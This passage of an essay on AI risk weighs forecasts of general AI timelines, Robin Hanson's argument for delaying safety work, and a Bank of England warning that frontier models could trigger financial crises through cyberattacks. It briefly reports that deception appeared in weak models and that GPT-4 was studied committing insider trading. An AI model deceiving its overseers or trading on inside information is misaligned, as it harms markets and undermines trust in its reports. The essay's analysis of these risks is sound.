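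*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later essay on the same blog, credits Cotra's report with predicting the AI boom but concludes that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". It says the current debate is over dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that most of those who expect later dates think today's methods will fail. Tallinn's 2011 estimate of at least a 10% chance of general AI by 2031 now looks cautious.

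Short-term forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the difficult mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

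This is strong evidence against confident claims that powerful general AI must be far away, but weaker evidence about any particular date, because eighteen months is a short record and forecasters may now overcorrect. Test results and revenue are also easier to measure than the ability to cause a catastrophe. Some careful forecasters still expect progress to slow, because AI research needs experiments and real-world data that faster software cannot supply. But even the simple extrapolations of economic impact they use suggest that AI will be able to do all remote work in about a decade.

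### Hanson's case for waiting

Critics can accept all this uncertainty and still argue that early work on the danger is wasteful. The economist Robin Hanson made this case in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He agreed that AI would eventually deserve a good deal of effort, but thought it was too early for that.

One reason is that people will later have real designs to examine and will know how businesses use them. Another is that money saved now can pay for more later. At a return of 5% a year, $1 million becomes about $2.7 million in twenty years. Hanson also worried that years of public alarm would lead people to dismiss the problem by the time it became urgent.

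Hanson allowed an exception for the "foom" scenario, in which one system improves so suddenly that nobody can influence it once it starts. People would then have to prepare early, because they don't know when it will happen. If the average wait is 200 years and the chance is the same every year, there is a 0.5% chance of it happening next year and about a 5% chance over the next ten years. But if progress takes many small steps that add up to 200 years, give or take 10%, there is almost no chance of it happening in the first ten.

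Hanson thought AI was much more likely to advance in small steps, as most innovation does. The best locomotives, for example, have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and citations of academic papers follow a similar pattern in every field. Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least a century. An earlier version of this estimate relied on AI researchers who thought their own specialities had come 5% to 10% of the way in twenty years. At a constant rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

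The interviewers replied that it could be useful to start building a research field even if AI was far off, because training researchers takes time and some of the problems they study now will probably recur in later systems. Hanson answered that nobody in the year 1000 could have done useful work on nuclear war or social media addiction. In his view, a field is worth building only shortly before people need it, so its supporters have to show that building it would take about as long as the time remaining.

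That is a sensible test, and by 2026 it favours starting. If the plausible dates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, a doctoral student who begins now will finish after some of them have passed. Safeguards take time too. The EU's common standard made kill switches compulsory almost eight years after the Chicago Fed recommended them, and a kill switch is far simpler than a reliable way to control general AI.

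Hanson's timeline has held up poorly, though other parts of his argument have held up better. Progress since 2019 has been very fast but has not come in a single jump, and problems such as deception appeared first in weak models. Researchers could study insider trading in a real system, GPT-4, and such experiments may well have been more productive than early work on abstract dangers, as Hanson would have expected. His warning about false alarms applies particularly to trading, because anyone who calls a linear regression an existential threat will find it harder to persuade people about a system that does pose such a threat.

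### How general models could reach the financial system

Financial authorities have started to concentrate on general models too. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally. The FSB's summary of the letter (FSB 2026) does not mention trading algorithms. Bailey's most immediate concern about AI is that "frontier" models, the most capable general ones, could make cyberattacks worse, and he asks governments to support the safe release of these models.

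According to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*, Bailey pointed out that cyber disruption can spread between countries through shared technology providers and infrastructure. If an attack stopped payments at several large banks, customers might try to withdraw their money wherever they still could. A general model could therefore start a financial crisis through a cyberattack, without making any trades.

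The letter also warns about debt in share markets. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, quotes Bailey on rising borrowing: "While it can reinforce rising markets, it can also intensify declines." Ordinary trading programs still matter because a cyberattack could set off the loops of forced selling described earlier as easily as any other bad news, and heavier borrowing would increase the selling.

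Bailey's letter gives no probability, and a cyberattack that caused a systemic crisis would still be far from human extinction. But the danger the letter warns of doesn't depend on trading programs becoming more intelligent.

The claim that the danger is many generations away is strongest for price predictors. Better versions may never be able to cause an existential catastrophe, because more accurate forecasts of share prices don't give a program new ways to act. The claim is no longer reliable for general models. Nobody has shown that today's models could cause an existential catastrophe, but their abilities have grown faster than most forecasters expected, and much more powerful systems could plausibly arrive within a few years.

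A trading firm can also switch from narrow programs to a general model without inventing anything. It only has to give the model access to its accounts and some tools, which thousands of cryptocurrency users have already done with small sums. How soon a firm could switch depends on when the next model goes on sale, and its own trading programs may have changed little in the ten years before.
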